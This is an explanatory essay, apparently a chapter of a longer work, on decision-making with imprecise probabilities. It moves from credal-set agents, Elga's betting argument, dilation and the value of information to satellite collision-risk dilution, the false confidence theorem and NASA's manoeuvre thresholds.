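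The first agent always takes the shorter route. The second also takes it as long as the record contains no crash, because it then estimates the probability of a crash as zero. The credal agent never crashes. After five recorded safe crossings of a cell, it can't rule out a crash probability of 0.37, because that probability makes the record a tenth as likely as a probability of zero would, and the agent's cutoff is one tenth.

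The experiment shows the danger of treating an observed frequency of zero as a fact, but Löhr and colleagues didn't include a Bayesian agent. One with a uniform prior would put the crash probability of the same cell at 1/7 after five safe crossings. That is slightly above the true value, which is about 0.10 if the three cells are equally dangerous. With the same concern for the worst cases, this agent would probably have taken the detour too.

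## Whether agents with imprecise beliefs choose consistently over time

The simulated car made one main decision, whether to take the detour, but most agents have to decide repeatedly, using what they have learned so far. An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best when the later steps arrive. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule is dynamically consistent. The main theoretical objection to credal sets is that an agent using one can be inconsistent, and may then abandon its own plan, pay to avoid information or pass up a guaranteed gain.

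### Two bets on rain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent never has imprecise probabilities. He imagines someone who offers an agent two bets on the same proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. The second offer comes right after the agent decides on the first. The agent knows in advance that both are coming, learns nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money. Suppose its probability for rain is imprecise, ranging from 0.1 to 0.8.

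| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet (against rain) | −10 | +15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| Second bet (on rain) | +15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | 5 |

Each bet alone has a negative lower expectation, so refusing it looks reasonable, but an agent that refuses both gets nothing when it could have had 5 for certain. An agent with one exact probability for rain can't make this mistake. It takes the first bet if that probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

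Elga claims only that the agent must take at least one of the bets, not that it must take both, since an agent confident of rain would do better taking just the second. If the agent applies maximality or E-admissibility to each bet separately, it may refuse both, because taking each bet is better than refusing it under some distributions in the set and worse under others.

Elga then looks for a rule that would forbid the two refusals and finds fault with each candidate. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of its range, 0.45. A ticket that pays 100 if it rains would then be worth exactly 45 to the agent. Elga argues that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability is also too thin to justify an exact price. The agent could instead narrow its range to the probabilities that fit its past choices. After refusing the first bet, it would keep only those from 0.6 to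 0.8, and so would accept the second. But an agent that followed this rule would become more confident of rain whenever it put on a raincoat, even though it had learned nothing about the weather.

### Planning both bets together

Elga originally listed maximin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets. He withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A maximin agent that looks ahead first works out how it would respond to the second bet. If it has taken the first bet, it will accept the second, because doing so raises its worst-case expected value from −5 to 5. If it has refused the first, it will refuse the second, which has a worst-case expected value of −7.5. Taking the first bet therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent takes both bets.

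This works only if the agent knows the second bet is coming. If the second offer is a surprise, a maximin agent refuses the first bet because its worst case is −5, and then refuses the second too. A precise agent takes at least one of the bets even if it doesn't know the second is coming.

An agent using maximality can compare complete plans. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both by 5 under every distribution, so the rule removes that plan and leaves the other three. But an agent that refuses the first bet, planning to accept the second, may still refuse the second if it considers that bet on its own. Elga asks why the earlier plan should matter to someone who cares only about money. Refusing the second bet would have been acceptable if the first had never been offered, and it has the same consequences in both cases. He therefore finds a rule against breaking plans no more plausible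 than a superstition.

That is a good objection to the idea that rationality itself requires the agent to stick to its plan. It matters less for a robot, because an engineer can compute a policy for the whole sequence and have the robot follow it. The problem returns if something unforeseen forces the robot to plan again.

Others reject Elga's premise. Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets, because he saw no obligation to use the same distribution for both choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established his principle about sequences of choices. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, object that Elga treats choosing a complete plan and making a series of separate choices as the same problem, which is correct for precise probabilities but not for sets of them. These replies show that refusing both bets is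 consistent with the theory of credal sets, but they don't make giving up a certain gain of 5 any more attractive.

### News that widens the range

In his errata, Elga also notes that maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. This can happen because of dilation, in which the agent's range of probabilities widens no matter what it observes.

Pedersen and Wheeler discuss a well-known example with two coins. Coin X is fair, and coin Y has an unknown bias. Someone tosses them independently and tells the agent only whether the results match. Before the news, the agent's probability that X landed heads is exactly 1/2. If Y lands heads with probability $\beta$, then

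$$P(\text{match})=\tfrac12\beta+\tfrac12(1-\beta)=\tfrac12, \qquad P(X\text{ heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\tfrac12\beta}{\tfrac12}=\beta$$

If the results differ, the probability that X landed heads is $1-\beta$. Since $\beta$ could be anything between 0 and 1, the agent's probability that X landed heads now covers that whole range, whether it learns that the results match or differ.

The philosopher Roger White regards this as a decisive counterexample to imprecise probabilities. The agent knew that X was fair, and it seems strange that comparing X with a coin it knows nothing about could undo that knowledge. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over $\beta$ keeps its probability at 1/2.

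James Joyce, another philosopher, replies that the news is highly relevant to X. If the agent knew that Y lands heads nine times in ten, a match would raise its probability for X to 0.9. The news is relevant for every value of $\beta$ except 1/2, but the agent doesn't know whether to raise or lower its probability for X.

The Bayesian's own calculations support Joyce. Suppose that after hearing of a match, the Bayesian watches ten more tosses of Y and sees nine heads. The probability that Y lands heads on the next toss is now 10/12, and so is the probability that X landed heads on the earlier toss. Without the news of the match, those ten tosses would have been irrelevant to X. The news therefore links X to an unknown quantity, even though it doesn't immediately change the Bayesian's probability for X. The wide range is defensible as a report of what the agent knows, but this doesn't settle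 whether the agent should act on the worst end of that range.

Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. When an agent has a set of distributions, an observation can leave its range for an event unchanged even though the two are correlated under some members of the set. They say that a modeller can therefore consistently treat the news as correlated with X and still keep the estimate for X at 1/2. They offer this as a possible model, not necessarily the correct one. (Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, dispute Pedersen and Wheeler's general account of when dilation occurs, but the calculation for the two coins doesn't depend on it.)

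Dilation is hard to rule out altogether. Henry Kyburg's theory avoids it by always using the most precise estimate available, which sometimes means departing from Bayes' rule. Wasserman and Seidenfeld, in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that anyone who accepts that fair coins exist can be immune to dilation only by giving up nontrivial lower and upper probabilities. So an agent that uses credal sets must accept that some observations will make its beliefs less precise.

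### Paying to avoid information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian who looks at it before choosing. The information lets the agent pick the best action for each case instead of one action for all cases, and the agent can still pick the same action every time.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates this with two urns, X and Y. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If X contains only black marbles and Y only white ones, the bet has an expected value of 1 for an agent that doesn't know which urn was chosen. An agent that finds out before deciding can accept the bet if the urn is X and decline if it is Y, which raises the expected value to 1.5.

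They then change what the agent knows. The two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but the agent doesn't know how the colors are divided between them. The probability of black is still exactly 1/2, so the bet is still worth 1. But once the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, as with the two coins. The table shows a maximin agent at each of the two stages.

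| Plan | Worst-case value at the start | Worst-case value once the agent knows the urn |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the urn, then bet | 1 | −1 |
| Learn the urn, then decline | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the agent prefers the plan of betting. After learning which urn it is, the agent prefers to decline, whichever urn it turns out to be. An agent that foresees this reversal knows that learning will leave it with 0, so it will pay any amount below 1 to bet without learning. Bradley and Steele compare this foresight to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the sirens.

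The agent loses the bet because it uses a different worst case for each urn. The worst case is that all the black marbles are in Y if the coin picks X, and that they are all in X if it picks Y. These can't both be true, and betting whichever urn the coin picks is worth 1 on average, however the marbles are divided.

The agent refuses information that every distribution in its set favours. Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the set as a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and another is sure that they are all in Y. Each would welcome the information if they could make the later decision alone, because they would then expect to gain 1.5. But the committee will make that decision together, and under maximin it will decline.

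With maximality, the agent may either bet or decline after learning the urn, so it can't predict what it will do. It is allowed to pay to avoid learning, but it doesn't have to. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always allows an agent to take free information, whereas maximin sometimes forbids it. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better. They conclude that an agent should accept that some options can't be ranked, rather than adopt a rule such as maximin that ranks them all.

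Even if the agent is permitted to take the information, the designer must still decide what it will do. An agent that always acts on one fixed distribution from its set never pays to avoid free information, but only because it then behaves like a Bayesian.

### What rectangular sets cost

A maximin agent can also become consistent by changing its set of distributions. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that maximin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the sets of distributions are rectangular and the agent updates each member by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the first-stage probabilities from one member and the probabilities that follow each first-stage result from any member, possibly a different one for each result. Robust planners rely on the same separation between stages when they use the Bellman equation.

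The set for the two urns isn't rectangular, because any distribution that puts six black marbles in X must put four in Y. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, treat the members of a set as experts and add new ones until they reach the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. For the urns, one of the added experts thinks that all twenty marbles are white. The bet then has a worst case of −1 from the start, so the agent plans to decline it and does. It has no reason to pay to avoid information. But its set no longer reflects the fact that half the marbles are black, and it turns down a bet that is worth 1 given that fact.

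The set the agent needs also depends on the order in which it will learn things. Suppose it will see the marble's colour first and then learn which urn it came from. The smallest rectangular set for that order keeps the probability of black at 1/2 but allows any probability that the marble came from X, even though a fair coin chose the urn. So the agent must know the order in advance, and it discards a different piece of knowledge for each order.

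Instead of enlarging its set, the agent could keep the original one and commit at the start to the plan with the best guarantee. For the urns, that plan is to bet regardless of what it learns. The agent then still takes the bet worth 1, but finding such a plan in a large problem can be NP-hard, as the results on robust MDPs showed.

### Goals that allow step-by-step planning

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, ask a related question about agents with a single distribution over models. A policy's expected return varies across models, and the agent must reduce these returns to one number. It could use their average, the worst of them, or a percentile, such as the expected return that the policy exceeds with 90 per cent probability. It could also use the average over the worst tenth of cases, called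 conditional value at risk (CVaR), or the entropic risk measure, an average that gives exponentially more weight to bad returns.

Benyamine and colleagues determine which of these goals always satisfy a Bellman equation whose values depend only on the agent's current state. They do this both when one unknown model holds throughout and when a new model is drawn from the same distribution at every step.

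| Goal | One fixed model | New model at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Best case | Yes | Yes |
| Average over models | No | Yes |
| Percentile, CVaR or entropic risk | No | No |

The result covers every goal that depends only on the distribution of returns and never rates a policy lower for having higher returns. No other goal of this kind works, even if the unknown probabilities at different states are independent.

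Dynamic programming builds the value of a whole problem from the values of its parts, so the objective must give the same answer whether it is applied part by part or to the whole at once. CVaR, the average over a worst fraction of outcomes, doesn't always do this. Suppose two independent returns are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worst tenth of each averages 0.05, so the two add up to 0.10. But the worst tenth of their sum averages about 0.30, because the two returns are rarely both very low.

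The average fails for a different reason. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process yields a reward of 1 at each step and then continues with an unknown probability, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, its average return over the possible models is about 1.386, but a Bellman equation that uses the average continuation probability, 1/2, gives 1.333. A process that has survived its first step probably has a higher continuation probability than average, and a state that records only "still running" omits this information.

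A Bayes-adaptive planner avoids the error because its state includes its belief. After one step, it raises the average continuation probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and values the running process at 1.545. The starting value is then $1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times1.545\approx1.386$, which is correct. The negative result for the average therefore counts against a shortcut, not against Bayesian planning. Benyamine and colleagues suggest that enlarging the state might also make dynamic programming possible for some of the other goals. Another option is to apply the risk measure again at every step, but the resulting goal is harder to interpret.

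### Bayesians who are averse to risk

A cautious Bayesian can reverse its plan in the urn example, like the maximin agent. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to each of two models, one with all the black marbles in X and the other with all of them in Y, and judges each option by the average over its worst tenth of models. At the start, the bet is worth 1 under both models, so it plans to bet. Once it knows which urn it is, the bet is worth 3 under one model and −1 under the other, so the average over the worst tenth is −1 and it declines. This agent would also pay to avoid learning which urn it is, although it has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. A sufficiently cautious version of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's rule has the same effect.

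Ordinary risk aversion doesn't cause this problem. An agent whose utility rises more slowly as its total reward grows still maximises expected utility, so it keeps to its plans and never loses by looking at free information. A planner can handle such a goal by including the reward collected so far in the state.

The objection therefore applies to agents that depart from expected utility, whether they use one distribution or many. It is strongest against a maximin agent that chooses afresh at each step using a set of distributions that isn't rectangular. At the urns, that agent gives up a bet worth 1 under every distribution it started with. The objection is much weaker against an agent that commits to a policy at the start, and it doesn't show that beliefs based on thin evidence must be exact. Hill calls such arguments the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics, but says that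 even if they succeed, the inconsistency has to be weighed against how well the alternatives deal with evidence.

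## How poor data can make a satellite collision look unlikely

Satellite operators must decide whether to move a satellite when another object is going to pass close to it, although they know neither orbit exactly and often have poor data. Most of them rely on a calculated probability of collision. In 2005 the engineer Salvatore Alfano described how, once tracking is poor enough, making it even worse lowers this probability. Engineers call this probability dilution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that it reveals a fault in using probability to measure ignorance at all. NASA's collision analysts and other statisticians have replied to their argument.

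### From tracking data to a probability

Software uses radar and other measurements to estimate where each object will be at closest approach and how large the error in that estimate is likely to be. The objects pass each other so fast that analysts can treat their paths as straight lines and consider only the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. The true separation is a point $y$ in this plane. The objects collide if $y$ lies within a distance $R$ of zero, where $R$ is the sum of their radii.

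Suppose the tracking gives an estimate $\hat y$ at a distance $D$ from zero, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $S$ in each direction. The standard calculation centres a normal distribution on the estimate and adds up the part that falls inside the collision circle:

$$P_c=\frac{1}{2\pi S^2}\iint_{\|y\|\le R} e^{-\|y-\hat y\|^2/2S^2}\,dy$$

The table gives the result for two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated miss of 50 metres.

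| Position uncertainty $S$ | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.002 |
| 35 m | 0.015 |
| 200 m | 0.0012 |
| 1,600 m | 0.00002 |

With an uncertainty of 16 metres, little of the distribution reaches the collision circle. At 35 metres, more of it does. As the uncertainty grows further, the same total probability spreads over a larger area while the circle stays the same size, so the share inside the circle falls.

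Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare this to two cars in a large car park. If someone reports that the cars are at opposite ends, they are clearly not side by side. If all we know is that both are in the car park, they are still probably not side by side, but only because most pairs of cars aren't.

Balch and colleagues point out that a falling probability would make sense if the spread came from real random motion. Suppose two satellites are on course to collide and one of them fires a faulty thruster in a random direction. The stronger the random push, the more likely they are to miss. But recalculating the same orbits from worse data doesn't move either satellite, so it doesn't make them any less likely to collide.

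### The most dangerous result the data can give

The calculated risk is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, so that $D=0$. Adding up the distribution in thin rings of radius $r$ then gives

$$P_{\max}=\int_0^R \frac{r}{S^2}\,e^{-r^2/2S^2}\,dr = 1-e^{-R^2/2S^2}$$

If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, the highest collision probability the analyst can calculate is $1-e^{-0.005}$, or about 0.005. The analyst will therefore be at least 99.5 per cent confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the tracking shows and even if they are about to collide. Such ratios are normal, because satellites are metres across, while the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

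Operators know that collision probabilities are small and use low thresholds. When Balch and colleagues wrote, NASA's conjunction team treated anything above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. To see how often such a rule works, suppose two objects really are heading for a direct hit. The estimated miss $D$ is then entirely due to error, and the quantity $e^{-D^2/2S^2}$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When $S$ is much larger than $R$, the collision probability is approximately this quantity multiplied by $R^2/2S^2$. It therefore exceeds a threshold $T$ with probability

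$$1-\frac{2TS^2}{R^2}$$

or never, if this expression is negative.

| $S/R$ | Direct hits flagged at 4.4 in 10,000 | Direct hits flagged at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | 98% |
| 20 | 64.8% | 92% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Balch and colleagues reached the same figures for the higher threshold by simulation, and found that this threshold never flags a direct hit once $S/R$ is above about 33.7. NASA's current threshold of 1 in 10,000 raises that limit to about 70.7. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, this means the rule never flags a direct hit if the uncertainty is above about 350 metres.

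In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman applied the same formula to three satellites' encounters from 2021 to 2024, with the decision made one day ahead. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the rule would have detected an average of 71 per cent of direct hits for Terra, 70 per cent for NOAA 20 and only 39 per cent for the Fermi space telescope. Adding up the collision probabilities suggests that the same rule removes 91 per cent of Terra's risk. An operator who reads those probabilities as long-run frequencies could therefore overestimate the protection the rule provides.

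### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues believe the problem extends far beyond satellites. Their false confidence theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, as long as the distribution's density stays finite. For any such method, there is a false statement about the quantity that is given a probability of at least 99 per cent in at least 95 per cent of repeated data sets. The same holds for any other levels of probability and frequency below 100 per cent.

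The proof takes four steps:

1. The density has a highest point, which may differ from one data set to another. Choose a number $\eta$ large enough that the highest point is no more than $\eta$ in 95 per cent of data sets.
2. Draw a region $B$ around the true value with an area of $0.01/\eta$.
3. In those 95 per cent of data sets, the probability of $B$ is at most its area times the highest density, which is 0.01.
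4. Probabilities add up to 1, so the statement "the true value is outside $B$" has a probability of at least 0.99. It is false, because $B$ contains the true value.

The satellite calculation works the same way. With an uncertainty of 100 metres, no circle of radius 10 metres can have a probability above 0.005, even if it contains the true value. Better tracking limits the problem to smaller circles but doesn't eliminate it. With an uncertainty of 1 metre, the same limit applies to every circle of radius 10 centimetres.

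The theorem is correct, but alone it is a weak objection to probability. The proof relies on a tiny region around the true value, which nobody knows, and few people would need to ask about that region. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a person who is 99.9 per cent sure that each ticket will lose is wrong about one of them but has not reasoned badly. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check, case by case, whether the affected statements matter. Those statements clearly matter for satellites, because the small region is the one in which the satellites collide. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) also treats dilution as a special case of false confidence.

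### Limiting belief in false statements

Balch and colleagues want a method to meet a condition they take from earlier work by Martin and Liu, which they call the validity criterion. For every false statement $A$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bel}(A)\ge 1-\alpha\big)\le \alpha$$

The probability here is over repeated data sets. For example, a method may give a false statement a belief of 99 per cent in at most 1 per cent of them.

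A confidence region satisfies this criterion. Suppose a procedure draws a region that contains the true value in 99 per cent of repeated data sets. The agent gives a belief of 0.99 to any statement that holds throughout the region and a belief of 0 to every other statement. A false statement can hold throughout the region only if the region doesn't contain the true value, which happens at most 1 per cent of the time. When tracking is poor, the region includes some values that lead to a collision and some that don't, so "collision" and "no collision" both have a belief of 0, which belief functions allow but ordinary probability doesn't.

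To apply the method to satellites, the analyst draws an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen confidence. The operator manoeuvres if the two ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. This test can miss a collision only if at least one ellipsoid fails to contain its object. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, each fails about 0.11 per cent of the time, so the test misses at most 0.227 per cent of collisions, even if the two errors are related.

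This limit is the same for good and bad tracking, as long as the errors are normally distributed and the analyst knows their size. Poor tracking produces larger ellipsoids and more alarms, not more missed collisions. Balch and colleagues stress that overlapping ellipsoids mean only that the data can't rule out a collision, so an operator with several days left before the possible collision should usually collect more data before moving the satellite.

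### NASA's case for presuming a miss

NASA's analysts agree that when tracking is poor, a low collision probability doesn't show that a satellite is safe, but they disagree about what an operator should do. Hejduk and colleagues recommend assuming that the objects will miss each other unless there is good evidence that they won't. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) develops this position with newer data.

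Their first reason is that nearly all close approaches end in a miss. Manoeuvres also interrupt a satellite's work, use fuel and occasionally go wrong, such as when a thruster sticks. If the data are too poor to locate the other object, they are also a poor basis for designing a manoeuvre that reduces the risk, and the operator has to make a larger manoeuvre when the object's position is less certain.

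Hejduk and Snow also argue that it is inconsistent to demand large manoeuvres whenever the data on a tracked object are ambiguous, because operators accept the risk from untracked debris every time they launch a satellite. A piece 1 centimetre across can disable a satellite, but tracking networks follow few objects smaller than about 10 centimetres. In a NASA model of low Earth orbit with 300,000 potentially lethal objects, about 92 per cent were untracked.

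This argument is weaker, because nobody can dodge an object without knowing it is there, and accepting that risk is no reason to accept one that an operator could avoid. Untracked objects do limit the benefit of avoiding tracked ones. If they account for 92 per cent of the risk to a satellite, avoiding every tracked object would remove only 8 per cent. But tracked objects are larger, and collisions with them can leave much more debris for everyone else.

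The number of manoeuvres is the most persuasive part of NASA's case. Hejduk and Snow used NASA's records from October 2018 to December 2023 to count how often different rules would have required a manoeuvre. The table shows the annual number of manoeuvres per satellite if the operator decides one day before the closest approach.

| Reason to manoeuvre | Satellites at 600–800 km | Satellites at 350–500 km |
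|---|---|---|
| Collision probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Probability below 1 in 10,000, but above it for some smaller uncertainty | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Collision circle touches a three-standard-deviation ellipse | 78 | 247 |

The second row comes from a proposal by Alfano, in which the analyst keeps the estimated miss distance the same, shrinks the uncertainty until the probability peaks, and uses that peak instead. Adding these cases would double the number of manoeuvres in the higher orbits and increase it by less than half in the lower ones, which Hejduk and Snow consider manageable. The ellipse rule, a simplified version of the test with two ellipsoids, would require about 68 times as many manoeuvres as the present rule in the higher orbits and 32 times as many in the lower ones. Hejduk and colleagues report that Balch himself doubted whether operators could use ellipsoid overlap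 in practice.

In *Satellite Conjunction “Probability,” “Possibility,” and “Plausibility”*, Hejduk and Snow describe a compromise tried by France's space agency, CNES, that resembles a credal set. CNES multiplies each object's covariance, or squared uncertainty, by a range of factors from 0.5 to 3 and calculates a collision probability for every combination. It recommends a manoeuvre if any of these probabilities exceeds the threshold, which it raised to about 5 in 10,000 to compensate. In effect, CNES acts on an upper probability. This protects against moderate errors in the stated uncertainty, but not against dilution. Halving both covariances only doubles the highest possible probability, so with these figures the rule never recommends a manoeuvre, even for a direct hit, once $S/R$ is above about 45.

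### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation is misleading here but defend the use of confidence distributions. A confidence distribution looks like a Bayesian posterior, but in repeated use its intervals contain the true value at their stated rate. Cunen and colleagues construct one directly for the distance between the satellites. The confidence that the distance is at most $R$ is the probability of getting an estimated distance at least as large as the observed one if the true distance were exactly $R$.

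Suppose the combined radius is 2, the observed distance is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.5. The confidence in a collision is then 0.22, while the Bayesian probability is just under 0.05. Cunen and colleagues also simulated satellites that barely collide, with a true distance of 1.99. They drew 100,000 data sets at each noise level. As the noise increased, the Bayesian probability of a miss rose. With the confidence distribution, confidence in a miss exceeded 95 per cent in only about 5 per cent of data sets.

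This matters because a confidence distribution is additive, meaning the confidence in a collision and the confidence in a miss sum to 1. Additivity alone therefore doesn't force an analyst to be falsely confident about the question operators ask. Cunen and colleagues claim this protection from false confidence only for statements about intervals, such as "the distance is at most 2". That is consistent with the theorem, which concerns statements that exclude a tiny region around the truth.

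This protection has drawbacks. A confidence of 0.22 in a collision doesn't mean that 22 per cent of such encounters end in a collision. An analyst also can't get the distribution for the distance by combining the distributions for the two coordinates, as a Bayesian could. Each new question may need its own construction, which would be awkward for a planner that has to reason about many connected quantities.

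### Tests on NASA's records

Two studies from 2025 compare the collision probability with a P-value, which is closely related to the confidence in a collision. The P-value is the probability that, if the objects were going to collide, the estimated miss distance would be at least as large relative to its uncertainty as the one observed. If the assumed collision is a direct hit, the P-value is $e^{-D^2/2S^2}$. The collision probability is therefore roughly this P-value multiplied by $R^2/2S^2$, and dilution comes from that second factor. An operator who manoeuvres whenever the P-value is above 0.01 will fail to act on 1 per cent of direct hits, regardless of tracking quality.

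Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, took 19,317 real encounters and created two versions of each, one with a collision and one with a miss. Both measures worked well when the misses were wide. When the misses were closer to the collisions, the P-value detected more collisions at any given false alarm rate.

They expected this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the theorem that the best way to separate two hypotheses is to compare how probable the data are under each. But by the same lemma, the collision probability would be the better test if true misses were spread evenly over the plane, because the data would then be about equally probable under every miss. The result therefore depends on where Carpenter and colleagues put the misses. It shows that the P-value is better at separating collisions from near misses, but not that using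 the P-value would prevent more collisions for the same number of manoeuvres in orbit.

Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, compared the collision probability with their P-value on about 75,000 unaltered encounters, using data from about 12 hours before closest approach. The collision probability reached 1 in 10,000 in 315 encounters, and the P-value did so in 11,576. Raising the P-value's threshold to 1 in 10 still left 5,246 alarms. They also prove that the collision probability can never exceed the P-value, because the collision circle lies entirely on one side of a straight line that touches its edge, and the P-value is the probability of everything on that side.

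Dividing all the covariances by 100, which makes the uncertainty ten times smaller, cut the number of alarms at 1 in 10,000 from 11,576 to 1,791. Better tracking would therefore remove much of the extra burden. No encounter in the data ended in a collision, so the counts show how many alarms the P-value rule would raise but not how many collisions it would prevent. Morris and colleagues cite a smaller, preliminary NASA estimate that a rule detecting 99.99 per cent of direct hits would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as now.

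### The prior and the cost of a collision

A Bayesian can object that the standard calculation uses a questionable prior. Morris and colleagues show that the calculation amounts to Bayes' rule with a flat prior, which treats every separation in an infinite plane as equally likely. Under this prior, the objects are in effect certain to miss before any data are considered.

A better prior probably wouldn't remove dilution. Carpenter and colleagues tried a prior that is flat only over the region that analysts search for close approaches, and found that it usually makes little difference. This prior typically gives a collision a probability of about one in a million. As tracking gets worse, the calculated probability moves towards that number instead of zero, so a collision still looks very unlikely.

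They also fitted a prior to past encounters, and this prior gave much more weight to small distances. For a combined radius of 10 metres, their fitted formula implies that about 3.6 per cent of encounters are collisions, or roughly 700 in their data set. Carpenter and colleagues suspect numerical problems, and Morris and colleagues got a very poor fit when they applied the method to data from the Hubble telescope. Because the data consist almost entirely of wide misses, the shape of the prior near zero depends on the formula the analyst chooses.

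The better Bayesian reply is that an operator should also consider how much damage a collision would do. Suppose a million objects pass within 10 kilometres of a satellite, at points spread evenly over that circle, and the combined radius is 10 metres. About one of them will hit. If the uncertainty is 1 kilometre, the calculated collision probability never exceeds 1 in 20,000, which is too low to trigger a manoeuvre under the usual rule. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching the collision, the operator would have to manoeuvre whenever the estimated miss distance was below about 3 kilometres, or some 92,000 times.

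Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a collision is than a manoeuvre. A Bayesian moves the satellite when the probability of collision exceeds the loss from a manoeuvre divided by the loss from a collision. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies that a collision is 10,000 times as bad. If that is right, the operator is correct not to move in any of these encounters, even though the only collision is then not prevented. If a collision is ten million times as bad, the threshold should be 1 in 10 million, and the rule would identify 99.8 per cent of direct hits with the same poor tracking.

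So the low probability can be correct. In this example, 1 in 20,000 encounters whose best estimate is a direct hit do end in a collision. Balch and colleagues ask how often a method would warn of a collision that is going to happen, while a Bayesian asks how often a collision would follow a warning. Both questions are legitimate, but only the answer to the second leads directly to a decision about whether a manoeuvre is worthwhile.

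NASA's threshold didn't come from such a calculation. Hejduk and Snow describe it as an acceptable balance between reducing risk and burdening missions, and admit that their field has been slow to combine likelihood with consequences. Operators mostly think about losing their own satellite, but debris from a collision would endanger every satellite in a similar orbit. An operator who counted that damage would have a reason to use a lower threshold.

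### Automatic manoeuvres

According to *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026), SpaceX, the largest operator, already applies criteria based on miss distance as well as probability. Its Starlink internet satellites manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and they made 207,152 such manoeuvres in six months. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) puts the total for a year at more than 355,000.

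At that threshold, the earlier formula gives a 99.7 per cent chance of flagging a direct hit when $S/R$ is 70.7, the point at which NASA's rule stops working. A test based on probability alone would not fail completely until $S/R$ reached about 1,290. SpaceX has thus largely overcome dilution while still using probability, but it accepts far more manoeuvres as a result. Morris and colleagues suggest that a guaranteed detection rate may also be worth the extra manoeuvres for large constellations that manoeuvre automatically, since small risks add up over many satellites.

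A low threshold can't correct wrong data. Oktenli warns that the collision probability depends on the objects' predicted paths, stated uncertainties and assumed sizes, and argues that crossing a threshold shouldn't be enough to authorise a manoeuvre. In October 2026, SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* reported that SpaceX sees operators who don't share their satellites' predicted positions as the main danger. If another satellite changes course unannounced, its true position may be far outside the stated uncertainty. The ellipsoid test and the P-value would then fail too, because they rely on the same estimates.

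SpaceX's practice and the example of the million encounters suggest that the threshold is mainly at fault, and the prior and additive probability much less so. Balch and colleagues are still right that the collision probability alone summarises the evidence poorly. In the first table, uncertainties of 16 metres and 200 metres give similar probabilities, 0.002 and 0.0012, although the first reflects good tracking and the second reflects mostly ignorance. Belief functions show that difference, but so does the full distribution from which the analyst calculated the probability.

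## When the true model is outside the agent's hypotheses

Every method of judging a satellite's collision risk fails when there is an unannounced change of course, because the true path isn't among those the analyst considers. Statisticians call this misspecification. More data may not fix it, so it is a harder problem for a learning agent than having too little data.

### Worlds too big to be a hypothesis

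Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that misspecification is normal for agents in the physical world. To learn, an agent has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts. Doing this for an exact description of the world would take far more computation than the agent can do, partly because the world often contains other agents as capable as itself.

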